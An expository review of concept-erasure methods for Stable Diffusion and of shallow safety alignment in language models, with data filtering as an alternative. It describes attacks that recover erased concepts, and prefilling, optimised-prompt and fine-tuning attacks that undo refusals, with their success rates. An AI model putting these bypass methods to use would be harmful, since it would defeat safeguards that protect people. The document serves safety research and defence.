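Avoidance lowers the ratio in the large brackets for the prompt "Snoopy". Another input may keep its old ratio, and the model then generates Snoopy again. Removal lowers $p(x_S)$, which makes Snoopy less likely for any input.

The edit has to lower $p(x_S)$ a great deal, though. If some input fits Snoopy ten times as well as it fits the beagle, a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies Snoopy's chance relative to the beagle's by $10^{7.5}$, or about 32 million. Making Snoopy a thousand times rarer in the prior would not stop the model from generating him. The formula is only approximate, as Ho and Salimans warned, but it suggests why a thorough erasure may need a large and damaging edit.

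### Seven methods under the same probes

Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods, including UCE, RECE, ESD-x and ESD-u, to Stable Diffusion v1.4. They erased ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and three art styles. They then used classifiers to check whether each concept still appeared.

Of the other three methods, gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on pictures of the concept, so that they become less likely under the model. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

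The table shows how often the classifiers recognised the erased concept under each kind of probe, and how often they recognised other concepts. For the unedited model, the rate was about 78%.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input search | Hostile prompts | Unfinished picture, early stage | Unfinished picture, later stage | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
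| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but their results differ widely under an automated search for an input that brings the concept back. The search restored the concept in 71.2% of pictures after UCE, close to the unedited model's rate, and in 0.6% after gradient ascent.

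The methods that resisted the search best also did the most damage elsewhere. Gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated concepts by about a third, while UCE reduced it by about three points. General damage doesn't explain why gradient ascent resisted the search, because recognition of the target fell almost to zero rather than by a third.

The methods differ considerably in how much accuracy on unrelated concepts they lose for a given resistance to recovery. ESD-u had half the recovery rate of ESD-x, at a loss of less than one point of accuracy on unrelated concepts. Task Vector resisted the search as well as STEREO did and kept 7.6 points more of that accuracy. Each method ran at a single setting, so the table gives one point for each of the seven methods rather than a trade-off curve. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, whereas Hong and colleagues give 1,000 as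 its usual number, so a longer run might have erased more and damaged more.

The "unrelated" concepts are the other 12 on the list, with ten pictures of each, so they include Picasso when the target is Van Gogh. The average therefore shows how much damage each method did but gives little information about which concepts were damaged.

### Probes that supply visual context

Two further probes gave the edited model part of a picture to work from, and some methods that had looked thorough did much worse on them. After RECE, adversarial prompts brought the concept back in only 7.2% of pictures. When the edited model instead completed a picture that the original model had started, the rate was 36.5% or 45.4%, depending on how much the original model had done. For STEREO, the rate was 3.2% when the edited model took over at the early stage and 21.2% when it took over at the later one.

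Zhang and colleagues' half-finished nude pictures showed that completion is closely related to the prior. But Lu and colleagues left the prompt in place, so their test mixes the prompted and unprompted predictions. At the later stage, the unfinished picture may already show some of the concept, in which case a high score partly reflects the original model's output. Gradient ascent scored 3.2% on the same test, so a model can still move the picture away from the concept at that point.

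In the other visual probe, the model had to fill in a missing area of a picture. The model edited with Task Vector had resisted the input search, but here it filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Its CLIP score inside the missing area was 25.9, compared with 26.9 for UCE and 29.5 for the unedited model. Even gradient ascent had a classifier score of 61.7%, but the classifier scores for this probe are of little use because the classifier was applied to the whole picture, about four fifths of which was already there.

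Lu and colleagues also added random variation during generation, which recovered a church in cases where the input search and the hostile prompts had both failed. Recognition was between 21.9% and 30.7% for UCE and the two ESD variants. They kept the best match out of 24 pictures for each prompt, so an ordinary user would see the concept much less often.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence that UCE and ESD do so is strong, since several different kinds of probe recovered the concept. The evidence that any method removed the concept is weaker, because it consists of failed attempts to recover it, and another probe might succeed.

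Lu and colleagues also infer the two categories from how the models behave under the probes. They don't report how often each edited model draws the concept from an empty prompt, which would most directly measure the concept's unconditional likelihood. They also looked at what the models drew in place of the target. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one neighbouring concept, while ESD gave varied pictures. They acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. It would, for example, if an engineer used UCE to make a model draw a dog in place of Snoopy. Task Vector and STEREO fit neither category well, and the study doesn't cover abstract targets such as violence.

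### What a successful probe proves

A probe that brings back an erased concept may have supplied part of that concept itself. The input search began as a way to introduce a new object to a model using example pictures, so it can succeed even with a concept the model has never learned.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) test whether an erased concept remains in a model. Their probe takes a signal for the concept from the original model and adds it to the edited model's activations, without changing the weights or the prompt. They tried it on six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable cases to test, and the probe brought the concept back in 40 of those 67.

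Recovery was common for everyday objects and nudity (26 of 28 combinations) and less common for art styles and copyrighted characters or logos (14 of 39). It succeeded in four of the six combinations tested with SPEED, so SPEED's null-space projection offers no special protection against it. This is expected from the algebra, because the projection controls which text vectors an edit affects and the probe bypasses the text.

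The count of 40 successes is probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran every test with two rules for where to apply the probe and counted the better result, and they had adjusted parts of the method after seeing test scores. When they fixed the probe in advance and generated new pictures of cats after a UCE edit, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with 76% in the main tests and 0 of 48 with a random signal. Fragments, such as cat fur without a cat, also counted as detections. On a version of Flux, the probe did little better than a random signal, bringing the concept back in 11 of 48 pictures compared with 8 of 48.

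The signal could also produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it, so the signal itself evidently carries a lot of content. Random signals of the same kind rarely revived the concept, so not just any disturbance is enough. Shi and colleagues don't establish how much knowledge remains in the edited model.

These studies lack a control model of the same kind that never learned the concept. If the probe failed on that model and succeeded on the edited one, the difference would measure how much of the concept the edit had left in the model.

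### Safety training that reaches only the first few tokens

Similar questions arise about refusals in language models. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is a product over the reply's tokens:

$$P(h|x)=P(h_1|x)\;P(h_2|x,h_1)\;P(h_3|x,h_1,h_2)\cdots$$

Safety training can bring this product close to zero by making $P(h_1|x)$ tiny and leaving the other factors unchanged. The model would then almost never begin a harmful reply, but it would be as likely as before to continue one.

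In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that training comes close to this extreme. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions by computing the KL divergence between each pair's predictions at every position in harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. For most of a harmful text, the chat model's predictions were still close to the base model's, so the training had produced what work on image models calls avoidance.

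A few fixed opening words were enough to make models without safety training look safe. When Qi and colleagues made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. Pretraining had already taught both models how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make the opening likely.

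Qi and colleagues blame the training data for this shortcut. People who write example replies don't start answering a dangerous request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never receives a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. A small rise in the raw score of a token with probability $p$ raises that probability in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Once a reply is under way, the text so far often makes the next token nearly certain, so the same training step changes its probability much less. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the base model's surviving preferences at later positions to a weak training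 signal.

Qi and colleagues propose training on the missing cases. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning of up to 100 tokens. Most of each batch was a retain set of harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers. After training, the model diverged considerably more from the base model at later token positions.

| Test | Before | After |
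|---|---|---|
| Attacks that supply the opening of the reply | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
| Optimised hostile text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changes to the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Win rate on general instructions | 51.8% | 49.5% |

The first three rows are attack success rates. The improvement was greatest for the attacks that most resemble the new training data, and smallest for optimised text, which still succeeded almost a fifth of the time. Usefulness fell slightly. The model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples, though in several cases less than before.

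Qi and colleagues tested a different defence against that threat. It penalises drift from the safety-trained model, mainly at the first five tokens of a reply. After training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. The model could still learn most new tasks, though its accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. In other fine-tuning studies, a KL penalty suppressed the intended change along with the unintended one. Concentrating the penalty on a few positions seems to avoid much of this. But the defence protects only models whose owner controls the training, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the penalty out.

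Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and later work suggests that shallow training isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text up to position 128. Its staged method produced about three times the total suppression of standard preference training, and the advantage persisted well beyond the opening. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. In its charts, the divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts and very low on general ones, as it should after a well-confined edit. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the alignment of current language models shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this rather than a new survey of models.

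A deep refusal is still a refusal, however. A model trained to stop halfway through a dangerous answer may know the rest of it.

### Filtering the data before the model learns

Keeping knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data is easier than removing it after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtering changes the prior itself, because the model is never trained on most of the text that would have made such content likely.

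The filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of the main training data. The second, which is optional, uses a small classifier to restore the flagged documents it classifies as harmless. The strictest model skipped the second stage, so all the flagged documents were removed from its training data. In the final phase of training, the classifier would have restored nearly half of the flagged documents, so the strict filter discards a good deal of harmless science. Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computation.

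O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, and in that format circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering did. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text and keeps them the same on harmless text.

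The difference was larger when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods could resist. This takes little computing in absolute terms, but O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to obtain good data. The dataset they used, together with the tests, cost its creators more than $200,000.

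They observed no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology, and included school and college biology as a check on neighbouring knowledge. Audits of other methods give some reason for caution, because damage tends to be concentrated in knowledge close to the target. They left virology and medical genomics out of the biology check because they judged that these subjects overlap too much with the filtered material, but these are also the subjects where a legitimate user would be most likely to notice a gap.

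Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking did, and the two methods together gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood both further training and a prompt containing the answer. These results come from small models that had no chat training and answered only multiple-choice questions.

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on everything. They suggest that a filter can keep out a precise scientific fact because it comes from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to comply needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. A model may also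 need some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test it directly.

A filtered model could also serve as the control that the image probes lacked. If an edited model relearns a subject much faster than a model that never learned it, the edit left knowledge behind. By this measure, the post-training methods that O'Brien and colleagues tested clearly left knowledge in the model.

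*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers already use basic data filtering, but that removing whole documents can discard good text along with bad. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that keeps all the text but directs what the model learns from the unwanted part into designated weights, which engineers delete after training. When biology was removed from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method preserved more of the other knowledge than filtering did at the same level of removal. Ponkshe and colleagues found no region of existing models that holds safety alone, but this method suggests that training can create a separate region for a subject if developers plan for it from the start.

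### When to confine a change and when to remove the content

Confinement is the sensible aim when correcting a fact. If a town now belongs to a different country, the model should name the new country, and it does no harm if some odd prompt can still bring out the old one. Erasing the old answer would make the model worse at history.

Refusals are similar, because they depend on who is asking and why. A doctor and a poisoner may need the same facts, so deleting them also keeps them from the doctor. Confinement also works on existing models and needs much less computing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that safety training and data filtering both require large amounts of computing and access to the training process. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, so what the model could produce without those filters matters less. For tendencies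 such as toxicity, data filtering has not been shown to work, so changing the response may be the only option.

The case for removal is strongest when nobody should be able to get the content and the weights are public. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, change its activations or switch off a filter, so if an edit only teaches the model to avoid the content, they may be able to recover it. In this case, holding the prior fixed preserves what the edit was supposed to eliminate. But removal either causes broad damage, as gradient ascent does, or requires a new training run that only the developer can afford.

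The two positions conflict over knowledge that is both useful and dangerous, such as virology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to satisfy both if the developer keeps the weights private. A filtered model can still use documents in its prompt, so the developer could leave the knowledge out of the model and supply it to trusted users from a database.
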